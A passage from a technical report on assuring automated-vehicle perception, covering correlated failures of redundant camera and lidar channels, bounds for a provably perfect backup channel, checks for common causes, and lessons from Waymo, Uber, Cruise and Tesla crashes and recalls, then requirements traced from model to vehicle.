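At a correlation of 0.6, the pair misses sixty times as many pedestrians as the multiplication predicts and is hardly better than one channel. Improving both channels doesn't solve this. When each channel's miss rate *p* is small, the joint miss rate is close to *ρp*, so adding the second channel reduces the miss rate by at most a factor of 1/*ρ*. In Gottschalk and colleagues' testing problem, a correlation of 0.01 raises the number of images required from 52 million to 37 billion.

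A small correlation coefficient can therefore be misleading, especially if the channels have different miss rates. In the earlier shuttle example, a tenth of the detector's misses occur in fog that also blinds the lidar. The correlation is only about 0.03, yet most of the credit for redundancy is lost. An assessor learns more from how often the second channel misses the pedestrians that the first has missed.

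Proving a low correlation takes a lot of data too. For two channels that each miss 1%, engineers would need about 38,000 independent encounters to show with 95% confidence that the correlation is no higher than 0.01, even if the true correlation is zero. If they instead tested the pair directly, they would need about 30,000 encounters without a joint miss to show that both channels miss the same pedestrian at most once in 10,000 encounters. The redundancy argument therefore saves testing only if engineers assume independence instead of demonstrating it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews proposals for reducing road testing and concludes that none can fully replace it.

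### Camera and lidar on the same objects

Real sensors differ from each other more than two views of a digit do. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded drives and noted which found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last two columns below are calculated from their published shares.

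| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

Distance explains part of the overall correlation, because both sensors struggle with distant objects. Within 10 metres the correlation is only 0.16, much lower than for two networks that see the same image. But the number of nearby objects missed by both detectors is still nearly twice what it would be if they failed independently. If the same correlation applied to two channels that each missed 1% of pedestrians, adding the second channel would reduce missed pedestrians by a factor of about six, instead of the factor of 100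 expected from independent failures.

When the camera detector in Cao and colleagues' study missed a pedestrian, the lidar detector missed the same pedestrian 64% of the time, compared with 51% for pedestrians in general. A manufacturer who applied the lidar's general detection rate to the camera's misses would therefore overestimate how many of them the lidar would catch. The rise from 51% to 64% matters more than the miss rates themselves. Those would be far too pessimistic for a shuttle, because the study scored single frames and counted a badly placed box as a miss, and because a lidar that stops the shuttle for any solid object doesn't have to recognise a pedestrian.

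Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared adding cameras with adding detectors in simulated street scenes, counting both missed objects and false detections. One detector with one camera was wrong about 19% of the time. Adding four cameras to the same detector reduced the errors common to all five views to 9.7%. Adding one detector of a different design to the original camera reduced the errors common to both detectors to 9.6%.

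The overlap in errors depended heavily on which detectors were paired. Two versions of YOLO, a family of detectors, shared roughly 62% of the errors that at least one of them made. FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, shared about 22%. This overlap limits how much even an ideal way of combining the outputs could gain, and practical rules gain less. Accepting every object that any of five detectors reported gave an average precision of 0.563, below the 0.588 of the best detector alone.

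*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) also found substantial correlations outside driving between models that shared similar algorithms, training data or a foundation model (a large pretrained model that developers adapt to different tasks). Using two suppliers may therefore provide less diversity than expected if both start from the same pretrained vision network.

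Radar is harder to judge, and Cao and colleagues leave it to later work. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, provide software that adds faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data, but they don't measure how often the three sensors fail together. A manufacturer that relies on radar will probably have to measure this for its own vehicle.

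### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which the multiplication is justified. Their work began with the shutdown system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it is free of faults. The second channel is hard-wired and much simpler.

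Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. "Perfect" means that B will never fail because of a design fault, however long it operates. If *p*A is the probability that A fails when needed, and *p*B is the probability that B is imperfect, then

*P*(both fail) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

The argument has four steps.

1. A perfect B never fails, so both channels can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
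3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and is the same on every occasion. Knowing that B has a fault somewhere tells an assessor nothing about whether A will fail this time.
4. The two probabilities are therefore independent, and their product is an upper limit on the probability that both channels fail.

Step 3 would not work if we replaced B's probability of imperfection with its failure rate. When B fails, the occasion is probably a difficult one, so A is more likely to fail too.

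A manufacturer should read the limit as a statement about confidence. Littlewood and Rushby interpret *p*B as the share of imperfect designs among all those that comparable engineering could have produced. If *p*A and *p*B are both one in 1,000, the limit is one in a million. But if the manufacturer fits the same B to every vehicle, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that B protects the whole fleet and a one in 1,000 chance that every vehicle has little more protection than A provides.

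An assessor must also estimate *p*A and *p*B, and a misunderstanding of the requirements could make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby put this shared doubt into a separate term, *C*, and assume that both channels certainly fail if the doubt is justified:

*P*(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B

If *C* is 10⁻⁵ and *p*A and *p*B are each 10⁻³, the result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing *p*A and *p*B tenfold still leaves the result just above 10⁻⁵, because *C* accounts for nearly all of it. British nuclear guidance recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ on claims about common-cause faults, so assessors there would seldom accept a smaller *C*.

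A learned pedestrian detector can be channel A but not channel B, because one missed pedestrian in testing disproves perfection and every detector described so far misses some. *p*B is therefore 1, so the limit is just *p*A and the second channel gets no credit. Better test results wouldn't help much, since a claim of perfection needs a precise specification and strong evidence, ideally a proof, that the channel meets it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that learned perception typically lacks such a specification, and that guarantees of robustness have so far worked only for relatively simple systems.

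They suggest a better candidate, a conventional system that keeps a drone inside a fixed portion of airspace, similar to the runtime assurance described earlier for aircraft. A second learned channel can still be worth having, because it may reduce how often a crude emergency system has to intervene. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that benefit but call multiplying the failure rates "naive", since nobody can feasibly validate independence at the very low rates required.

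### When both channels use the same sensor or map

Like the checkers described earlier, a channel B that takes its list of objects from the camera detector cannot react to a pedestrian the detector has missed, even if engineers have proved that its program meets the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby raise this objection to several proposed safety functions that check a car's actions against the same picture of the road the main system uses.

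The error is in the requirement, so it belongs in *C*. If dirt on a shared camera hides a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, the limit rises from one in a million to slightly more than one in 10,000, no matter how carefully engineers have proved the program. A shared map has the same effect. If it omits a new crossing, the planner may not slow down, and a monitor that checks the planner's speed against the same map will approve that speed.

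Giving B its own lidar removes its dependence on the camera, but B could still fail to protect a pedestrian. Engineers might prove that the program brakes whenever enough laser points return from the lane. Whether enough points return from a person in dark clothing, or in fog, depends on physics that the proof doesn't cover.

### Checks for common causes

An assessor can start by tracing both channels from sensor to brakes and marking every part, data source and assumption they share.

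| What the channels share | How it could defeat both | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Power, clock, mounting or computer | one fault stops, delays or misaligns both | tests that disable each shared part |
| Weather, heat or dirt | both sensors degrade at the same time | tests with the same condition applied to both |
| Map or object list | a missing entry hides the hazard from both | tests with the entry deleted |
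| Training data, labels or pretrained network | both learn the same gap | the origin of each model and its data |
| Requirements | neither channel has to detect a certain hazard | a review by people who wrote neither specification |

Training labels can cause redundant channels to fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers often use another AI system to label training data. If a lidar detector labels the images used to train a camera detector, the camera detector may learn to ignore whatever the lidar detector misses, even though the two sensors share no hardware.

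Heat is another easily overlooked cause of shared faults. Possenti and colleagues cite separate studies showing that temperature causes calibration drift in lidars and in radars, so one hot day could affect both. Their software has 94 fault routines at four levels of severity and can apply them in bursts, which is useful for studying consecutive missed frames. The assessor should ask for runs in which related faults begin together, because testing each sensor's faults while the other sensor works normally would make the pair look more reliable than it is.

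The supplier should also report how often both channels detected the pedestrian in the same encounter, how often only one did, and how often neither did. Two separate miss rates don't contain this information. The supplier should break these figures down by distance, lighting, weather and type of road user, because a good overall result can hide a condition in which both channels fail.

Engineers can save effort by collecting the first channel's misses and checking the second channel on each. As with a runtime monitor, about 300 catches in a row would support a claim that the second channel catches 99% of those misses. But 300 frames of the same hidden pedestrian count as one miss, and misses collected on clear days don't show how the second channel performs in fog. Engineers also have to repeat the check after retraining.

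The safety case should include an estimated frequency for each shared cause that remains. If fog blinds both sensors in one encounter in 10,000, training the camera detector further cannot bring the joint miss rate below that. The manufacturer would have to add a sensor that works in fog or keep the shuttle off the road when fog is likely.

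## Checking the argument against accidents

Accidents and recalls are a useful check on the tests and arguments described so far because they include failures that nobody thought to test for. Two federal agencies publish much of the American record. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and investigates suspected defects, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes. Manufacturers also file a report with NHTSA when they recall vehicles, and for driverless cars the remedy is usually new software.

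Three questions help compare the cases. Would a test of the component alone have shown the problem? Would a safety argument about the whole system have had to address it? Would the people writing that argument have done so in practice?

Recall reports need careful reading because "component" means something different in them. In three recent filings, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, names its entire automated driving system as the defective component and leaves the cause field blank. An assessor has to try to infer from the description of events whether perception, prediction or planning failed, which is sometimes impossible.

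### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 robotaxis that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The first six events it lists happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo says this happened because the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

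In Phoenix, the component was plainly at fault. Recognising a sign is a perception task, and a test set with enough ramp-closure signs would probably have exposed the misses without a vehicle or a simulator. The misses might not have been noticeable in an overall score, because if one in 1,000 signs in a test set is a closure sign, missing all of them lowers the detector's recall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

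The Bay Area events are harder to attribute to a particular component, because a planner that ranks hazards wrongly can steer the car into a closed lane even if the perception system has detected every cone.

All 13 events happened on three days, and cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. Anyone estimating a failure rate should therefore treat the 13 as perhaps a handful of independent failures. Several cars may also reach the road workers before anyone at the company has reacted to the first.

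The cars in Phoenix lacked one safeguard, a reliable second source of information about closures. The closures were planned in advance, so a current list could have kept the cars away even if they missed the signs. Waymo's remedy included better identification of planned closures, better recognition, a lower speed whenever a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and more help from remote staff.

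Every driverless car in the fleet had the new software by 29 June. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

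Roadworks are routine, so any argument for driving on freeways has to cover them. Waymo had investigated this hazard in the spring and judged its remedy good enough to resume service, but its cars still entered a closure just over four months later. Requiring an argument to address a hazard therefore doesn't guarantee that it will do so adequately. It is unclear whether the November failures had the same cause as the earlier ones, so the June software may have fixed one fault and left another.

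### The 2018 death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was almost 10 pm, but the road was dry and had street lighting, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car was a modified Volvo with a human operator behind the wheel.

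The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. But according to the investigation, quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It also changed its label for her several times. *Blind Spot* explains that each change reset the tracking, so the system did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. The table combines that account with times from Smart Cities Dive.

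| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | detected an object |
| 5.6 to 1.5 s | changed the label repeatedly and reset the tracking each time |
| 1.5 s | planned to swerve around her, treating her as stationary |
| moments later | identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan |
| 1.2 s | recognised that a collision was imminent |
| 0.2 s | alerted the operator that the car was slowing down |

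The car was travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) with 1.2 seconds left before impact. At that speed, it would have been about 100 metres away when it first detected her. With the half-second delay and moderate braking of 4 metres per second squared used earlier, it would have needed about 49 metres to stop.

A test that counted only detections would have scored those 5.6 seconds as a success. A test of the labels over successive frames would have shown that they were wrong and unstable, so the component was partly at fault. But the changing labels were dangerous mainly because the rest of the system discarded the object's history whenever its label changed. If the system had kept that history, it could have detected that something was crossing the road without identifying it.

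Uber's developers had also disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because those functions behaved erratically, and Volvo's collision-avoidance function was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Last-moment emergency braking would have helped, though perhaps not enough. If the car had started braking at 8 metres per second squared half a second after recognising the emergency, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 39 km/h.

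That left only the operator, who was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

Anyone making a system-level argument would have had to explain what protected a person crossing outside a crosswalk once both braking functions were off. If the answer was the operator, they would have needed evidence that someone sitting alone through hours of uneventful driving stays alert and can react in time. The Uber unit had no formal safety plan. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. At 40 mph, that leaves over 70 metres, which is enough distance to stop.

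### Correct detections followed by the wrong response

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a failure in which perception worked. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo says the defect is that its cars may slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

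A better water detector would not have changed this. A component test would have counted the car's output as correct, and only a test that included the planner could have shown what the car did next. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, so engineers must decide how certain the estimate of the water's depth must be before the car stops. That decision belongs in the safety argument for the whole system.

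On the day of the event, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. This interim remedy narrowed the operating domain but left the cars' response to detected water for a later fix. Its effectiveness depends on how well Waymo can predict floods, which the detector's test results don't measure.

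The collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 was far more serious. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical cause, concluded that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car. After hitting her, the robotaxi classified the impact as a side collision and pulled over, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with injuries.

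Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors behind this decision. The system failed to locate the woman after the impact, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. These are perception errors too, but a test set of pedestrians standing and walking in front of a car would not reveal them.

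Pulling over was dangerous in this accident because a person was under the car. It is a sensible fallback after a minor side collision because it clears the road for other traffic, and a developer might well have counted it as a safeguard. A system-level argument has to show that each fallback is safe in the situations that trigger it, including when the car is mistaken about the situation.

### Stopped school buses

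In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Its cars already had a feature that stopped them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how the two interacted. A car would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drive on while children could still be crossing, because the new predictions indicated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

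The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing school buses, and the company updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

A test of the prediction component alone would probably have missed this. The new method may have been more accurate on average, since Waymo does not describe its predictions as generally worse. The feature for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before the update, so a separate review might have passed it too. A closed-loop test with a stopped school bus should have exposed the problem with combining the two, if the bus stayed there long enough.

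The problem recurred after the update. On the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with strobing red lights and two extended stop arms. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved off.

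This time the car had behaved correctly and stopped safely before it requested help, but the human agent acting as the fallback gave a wrong answer that led to a violation. A component rating couldn't have shown this, because the error came from a person. A safety case for the whole service would need to cover how often agents answer wrongly, what they can see and how much time they have. It could also require the car to stay where it is if an agent's answer conflicts with its sensor data.

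Koopman comments in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully address the problem. The two failures help explain why. Waymo corrected one way its vehicles could pass a stopped school bus, but the hazard remained because the remote agent provided another.

### A visibility monitor that warned too late

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car while a person supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it introduced a runtime monitor to detect when something such as glare impairs the cameras. The monitor is meant to warn the driver, who is the fallback.

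NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect that common conditions had impaired its view, or it alerted the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA found some of these crashes in material from Tesla, and in each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

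The detector and the monitor therefore failed together because they share the same cameras, which makes this a common-cause failure. Radar might have provided a separate check. NHTSA has asked for the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, but not the other six.

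Component tests could have shown part of this, because engineers can run a detector and a monitor on images with glare, fog and dust and count the cases in which both fail. But those counts would not show whether drivers respond in time. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of one visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. That change would not affect the monitor's detection rate, even if fewer drivers noticed the alert.

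A system-level argument would need the timing of each step from the moment visibility deteriorates to the moment the driver brakes. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the delays between poor visibility, recognition, alert and disengagement. It also asked for the monitor's thresholds and its correct alarms, false alarms and misses, what Tesla had given up when it reduced false alarms, and what studies supported the change to the alert.

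NHTSA sent that letter in July 2026, more than 20 months after opening its inquiry. By then the inquiry covered about 3.2 million vehicles. UL 4600 does not cover supervised systems, so another standard or a regulator has to require these figures.

### The three questions compared

| Case | Would a component test have shown it? | Would a system-level argument have had to address it? | What happened in practice |
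|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, ramp-closure signs | yes, with enough such signs in the test set | yes | cars entered another closure after the remedy |
| Uber, Tempe | partly: the unstable labels, but not the lost history or disabled brakes | yes | the unit had no formal safety plan |
| Waymo, flooded road | no | yes | Waymo restricted operation after the event |
| Cruise, dragging | not with an ordinary pedestrian test | yes | the car pulled over with a person under it |
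| Waymo, school buses and the update | probably not | yes | Waymo found the interaction after release |
| Waymo, school bus in Austin | no | yes | the agent's wrong answer overrode a correct stop |
| Tesla, poor visibility | partly: the missed vehicles and conditions, but not the driver's response | yes, though not under UL 4600 | NHTSA was still requesting the evidence in 2026 |

The third column says "yes" in every row, which makes the system-level approach look better than it is. An argument about the whole system must by definition cover every serious hazard, so after any accident, one can say it should have covered that hazard too. It is more informative to ask which of these failures a competent team could have written down beforehand.

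Almost any list of road hazards would include closed ramps, people crossing away from crosswalks, floods and glare. In those cases, the difficulty was responding adequately and showing that the response worked. The other three cases are less obvious, because an engineer would have had to imagine a courtesy feature reacting to a new predictor, a remote agent misjudging a bus in plain view, or a car pulling over with someone trapped under it. All three involve a function added to make the service safer or smoother. A hazard analysis that starts only from the detector's possible errors would miss them, so engineers should also check what happens when each feature, fallback or remote service acts at the wrong time.

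The choice of cases biases the last column. When engineers anticipate a hazard and deal with it properly, there is usually no accident to investigate, so these seven failures can't show how often system-level arguments work.

### What accident records leave out

Monitor coverage, the share of dangerous detector failures that the monitor stops, can't be calculated from accidents alone, because failures that a safeguard catches rarely enter the public record. Suppose two fleets each have ten accidents. In the first, the detector failed dangerously 1,000 times and the monitor stopped 990 of those failures. In the second, the detector failed dangerously 11 times and the monitor stopped one. Coverage is 99% in the first fleet and 9% in the second, but the accident files for each would contain ten monitor failures. Tesla's nine crashes likewise show that its monitor can fail, and that the failures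 can be fatal, but not what share of dangerous detector failures it stops.

The same selection can make component tests look less useful than they are. Developers who test a detector well remove many faults before release, and trackers and second channels compensate for many of the errors that remain. The remaining accidents will tend to involve combinations that component tests don't cover. A manufacturer that stopped testing components because of the table would soon see more accidents of the first kind.

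Whether anyone notices a failure also depends on who is watching. NHTSA opened its inquiry into Waymo and school buses after a media report about one car in Atlanta. In Austin, school buses had cameras that recorded vehicles passing their stop arms, and the school district reported multiple incidents. A company with the same problem in a city without such cameras could appear to have a better record.

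Manufacturers also control much of the detail. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so outsiders can't tell whether a detector, a planner or a fallback stopped the cars.

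A collision may include a partial success. The NTSB reported that a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. A simple count would treat this collision and the one in Tempe as one failure each. To judge how much the braking helped, an assessor would need the impact speed and an estimate of what would have happened without braking.

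Events without a collision are often better evidence than collisions, because there are more of them and they show failures before anyone is hurt. Waymo's school-bus filing is useful for this reason. A reviewer should ask a manufacturer for a similar record of every monitor intervention, emergency stop and request for remote help, whatever the outcome. Together with the distance driven, those records would show how often the component needs a safeguard to intervene and how often the safeguards succeed.

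## Carrying a rating into another system or past an update

Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after a software update, so tests from before August 2025 were a poor guide to how the cars behaved that autumn. Evidence about any learned component has the same weakness, because it applies to one version of a model, running on particular hardware with images from a particular camera. When a manufacturer buys the component, moves it to another vehicle or retrains it, an assessor has to work out which evidence still applies.

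According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a claim about a deployed robot can lapse without any obvious failure. The causes the paper lists include firmware updates, recalibrated sensors, different payloads and new users, several of which leave the learned component unchanged.

### Parts developed for no particular vehicle

Suppliers often develop a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), calls such a part a safety element out of context and includes examples for a whole system, a hardware component and a software component.

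The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, explains the procedure for software. The supplier assumes safety requirements, develops the part to meet them and writes a safety case showing that it does. The buyer receives a safety manual that lists these requirements and the "assumptions of use", conditions the buyer has to meet. The part's integrity level holds only if the real vehicle matches the assumed one.

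The integrator, the company that builds the part into a vehicle, must derive its own requirements from the vehicle's hazards and check that the supplier's assumed requirements match them. It must also show that every assumption of use holds. If it can't, it has to add safety measures or find another part. ZVEI warns that buyers can easily overlook the effort this takes.

The pedestrian detector's manual might specify a camera 1.4 metres above the road, a rate of ten frames a second and a vehicle that can stop in less than 50 metres. A shuttle manufacturer that mounts the camera on the roof breaks an assumption of use, even if it doesn't change the software.

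The procedure suits ZVEI's examples, such as microcontrollers and communication software, better than a detector. ZVEI doesn't treat software failure as probabilistic, because a fault either violates a safety requirement or it doesn't. A detector that misses 10% of pedestrians at night needs requirements that specify error rates, and those rates hold only for a stated mix of conditions. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* adds that engineers can fully specify perception only by defining a training set, and offers the out-of-context workflow only as a hint for organising development.

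ISO 26262's rule on unneeded functions also fits neural networks poorly. The standard accepts these functions if the integrator can make sure they stay inactive. But a network trained to detect pedestrians, cyclists and animals has no separate block of code for animals to deactivate. Even if the integrator ignores the animal detections, the training on animals still influences what the network labels as a pedestrian.

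### Judging an assembly from its rated parts

An integrator who has a rating for every part may want to combine them into a rating for the vehicle. Barbedienne and colleagues studied this problem for simulation models, which companies often assemble from several suppliers' work. They reviewed five frameworks: PCMM, NASA's standard, a European Commission regulation on driverless vehicles, and white papers from the industry association Prostep ivip and from their own institute, IRT SystemX. None gives a systematic way to judge an assembly from its rated parts. Errors that are acceptable in each model can add up to an unacceptable error in the assembly, and connected models can behave in ways that none of them does alone. The frameworks also rely largely on what developers report about their own models, which is a serious weakness when the developer is an outside supplier.

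Their alternative is to ask how far a part's error moves the output on which a decision rests. If a large error in one model barely changes that output, its rating matters little for that decision. Engineers have several ways to measure this, each with limits:

- Local sensitivity analysis changes each parameter slightly and records how far the output moves. With *p* parameters it needs only *p* + 1 runs, but the answer holds only near the starting values.
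- The Morris method repeats such changes from *r* random starting points, which takes *r*(*p* + 1) runs. It ranks the parameters but doesn't measure precisely how they interact.
- Sobol indices divide the variation in the output among the parameters. They require independent parameters, an output that is a single number, and many more runs.
- Granger causality and lasso regression need data from just one run, but they look for linear relationships and can miss others.

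Thresholds make the local method risky for a vehicle. In the stopped-car example from Salay and colleagues, the tracker keeps a vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Going from two missed frames to three changes nothing, so misses would look harmless in a test of that small change. Computing time is also a problem, since the Morris method takes 220 runs with ten parameters and 20 starting points. If each run took three days, as in the closed-loop detector tests by Schreier and colleagues, one computer would need about 22 months.

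A more basic difficulty is that these methods analyze parameters or individual variables, while the integrator wants to know about a whole part. Neural network researchers sometimes remove neurons to see which ones matter, but removing a model from a simulation leaves the next model without an input. Barbedienne and colleagues suggest replacing the model with a simplified or degraded version, an idea they say still needs a method. Any answer would apply only to the scenarios tested, and only if each model stays within the range where its developers validated it.

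Barbedienne and colleagues worked with simulation models and did not try their approach on a learned component in a vehicle. The question and the idea of substitution both transfer well. A detector outputs a short list of boxes that engineers can easily corrupt on purpose, whereas changing its millions of weights one at a time would tell them very little. Tanaka and colleagues did much the same when they added errors to perfect detections and let a planner drive. The condition about validated ranges is hard to carry over, because nobody can choose what a car's camera will see the way an analyst chooses a simulation's inputs.

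### Tracing a model's requirements back to the vehicle

If ratings don't combine, the integrator needs to know which facts about the vehicle each of the component's requirements is based on. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York, 2025) traces these links for a system that keeps a car in the middle of its motorway lane. In its example, a car 1.8 metres wide travels at 31 metres per second (112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide. A learned detector finds the lane markings, a tracker estimates the car's position between them, and a controller steers.

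| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | stays in the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ an hour |
| Perception | sideways position error above 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row; markings extrapolated from earlier detections for at most 0.94 s |
| Model | accuracy of at least 0.889; recall above 0.910; precision above 0.995; average mean squared error of correct detections below 0.66 m |

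An integrator can use the chain to check what happens in a different vehicle. The car has 0.95 metres of lane on each side, so a position error of 0.66 metres leaves some room. A truck 2.5 metres wide has only 0.60 metres on each side, so an error that the requirement allows could put it over the line.

The time allowed by the 143-frame limit depends on how fast the computer processes frames. The study pairs a limit of 94 frames with one of 0.94 seconds, which implies 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.4 seconds and the car travels 44 metres. At 30 frames a second, they last 4.8 seconds and the car travels 148 metres. A supplier should therefore state such limits in seconds.

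The accuracy requirement depends partly on safeguards outside the model. Shahbeigi and colleagues first calculated that the model needed an accuracy of 0.973, allowing for errors that persist from frame to frame. They then relaxed this to 0.889, citing safeguards elsewhere in the architecture and the results of offline validation. The relaxed figure permits about four times as many errors, but they don't say how much of the change each safeguard justifies. An integrator whose vehicle lacks those safeguards might need the original 0.973, but couldn't tell this from the 0.889 figure alone.

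The position requirement is also doubtful. Mean squared error is in square metres, so a value of 0.66 means a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is above the limit the requirement is meant to enforce. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to later work, so their numbers are best read as an illustration. The traceability is still valuable because it made these problems possible to find.

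### The shuttle and the car, recalculated

The supplier's pedestrian detector finds people up to 50 metres away in both vehicles. Whether that is far enough depends on the vehicle's stopping distance. The table applies the earlier formula to the original delay and braking rate, then to other values. The two lowest braking rates are the emergency and comfortable rates of the simulated car used by Salay and colleagues.

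| Delay and braking | Shuttle at 20 km/h | Car at 60 km/h | Highest speed for which 50 m is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, 4 m/s² (original) | 6.6 m | 43.1 m | 65 km/h |
| 1 s, 4 m/s² (planner waits five more frames) | 9.4 m | 51.4 m | 59 km/h |
| 0.5 s, 3.2 m/s² (25% heavier, same braking force) | 7.6 m | 51.7 m | 58 km/h |
| 0.5 s, 2.86 m/s² | 8.2 m | 56.9 m | 55 km/h |
| 0.5 s, 2.01 m/s² | 10.5 m | 77.4 m | 47 km/h |

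The shuttle has at least 39 metres to spare in every row. The car has 7 metres to spare in the original design, and either a more cautious planner or a heavy load uses them up. The manufacturer could fix the problem without a better detector by limiting the car to 55 km/h, provided the brakes always slow it by at least 2.86 metres per second squared.

These are minimum distances. They assume that the detector finds the pedestrian in the first possible frame and that the car may stop right in front of them. Salay and colleagues leave a gap of 4 metres, which would add 4 metres to every distance in the table.

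Some monitors contain a similar braking formula, and a monitor with an outdated formula can fail to prevent collisions. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* proposes linking the monitor's settings to the engineering models of the vehicle, so that a new mass or braking force updates them automatically. The learned controller has no such settings, so if the change makes it perform too badly, for instance by reaching its destination less often, engineers have to fine-tune it, retrain it or design a new one.

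### What survives retraining

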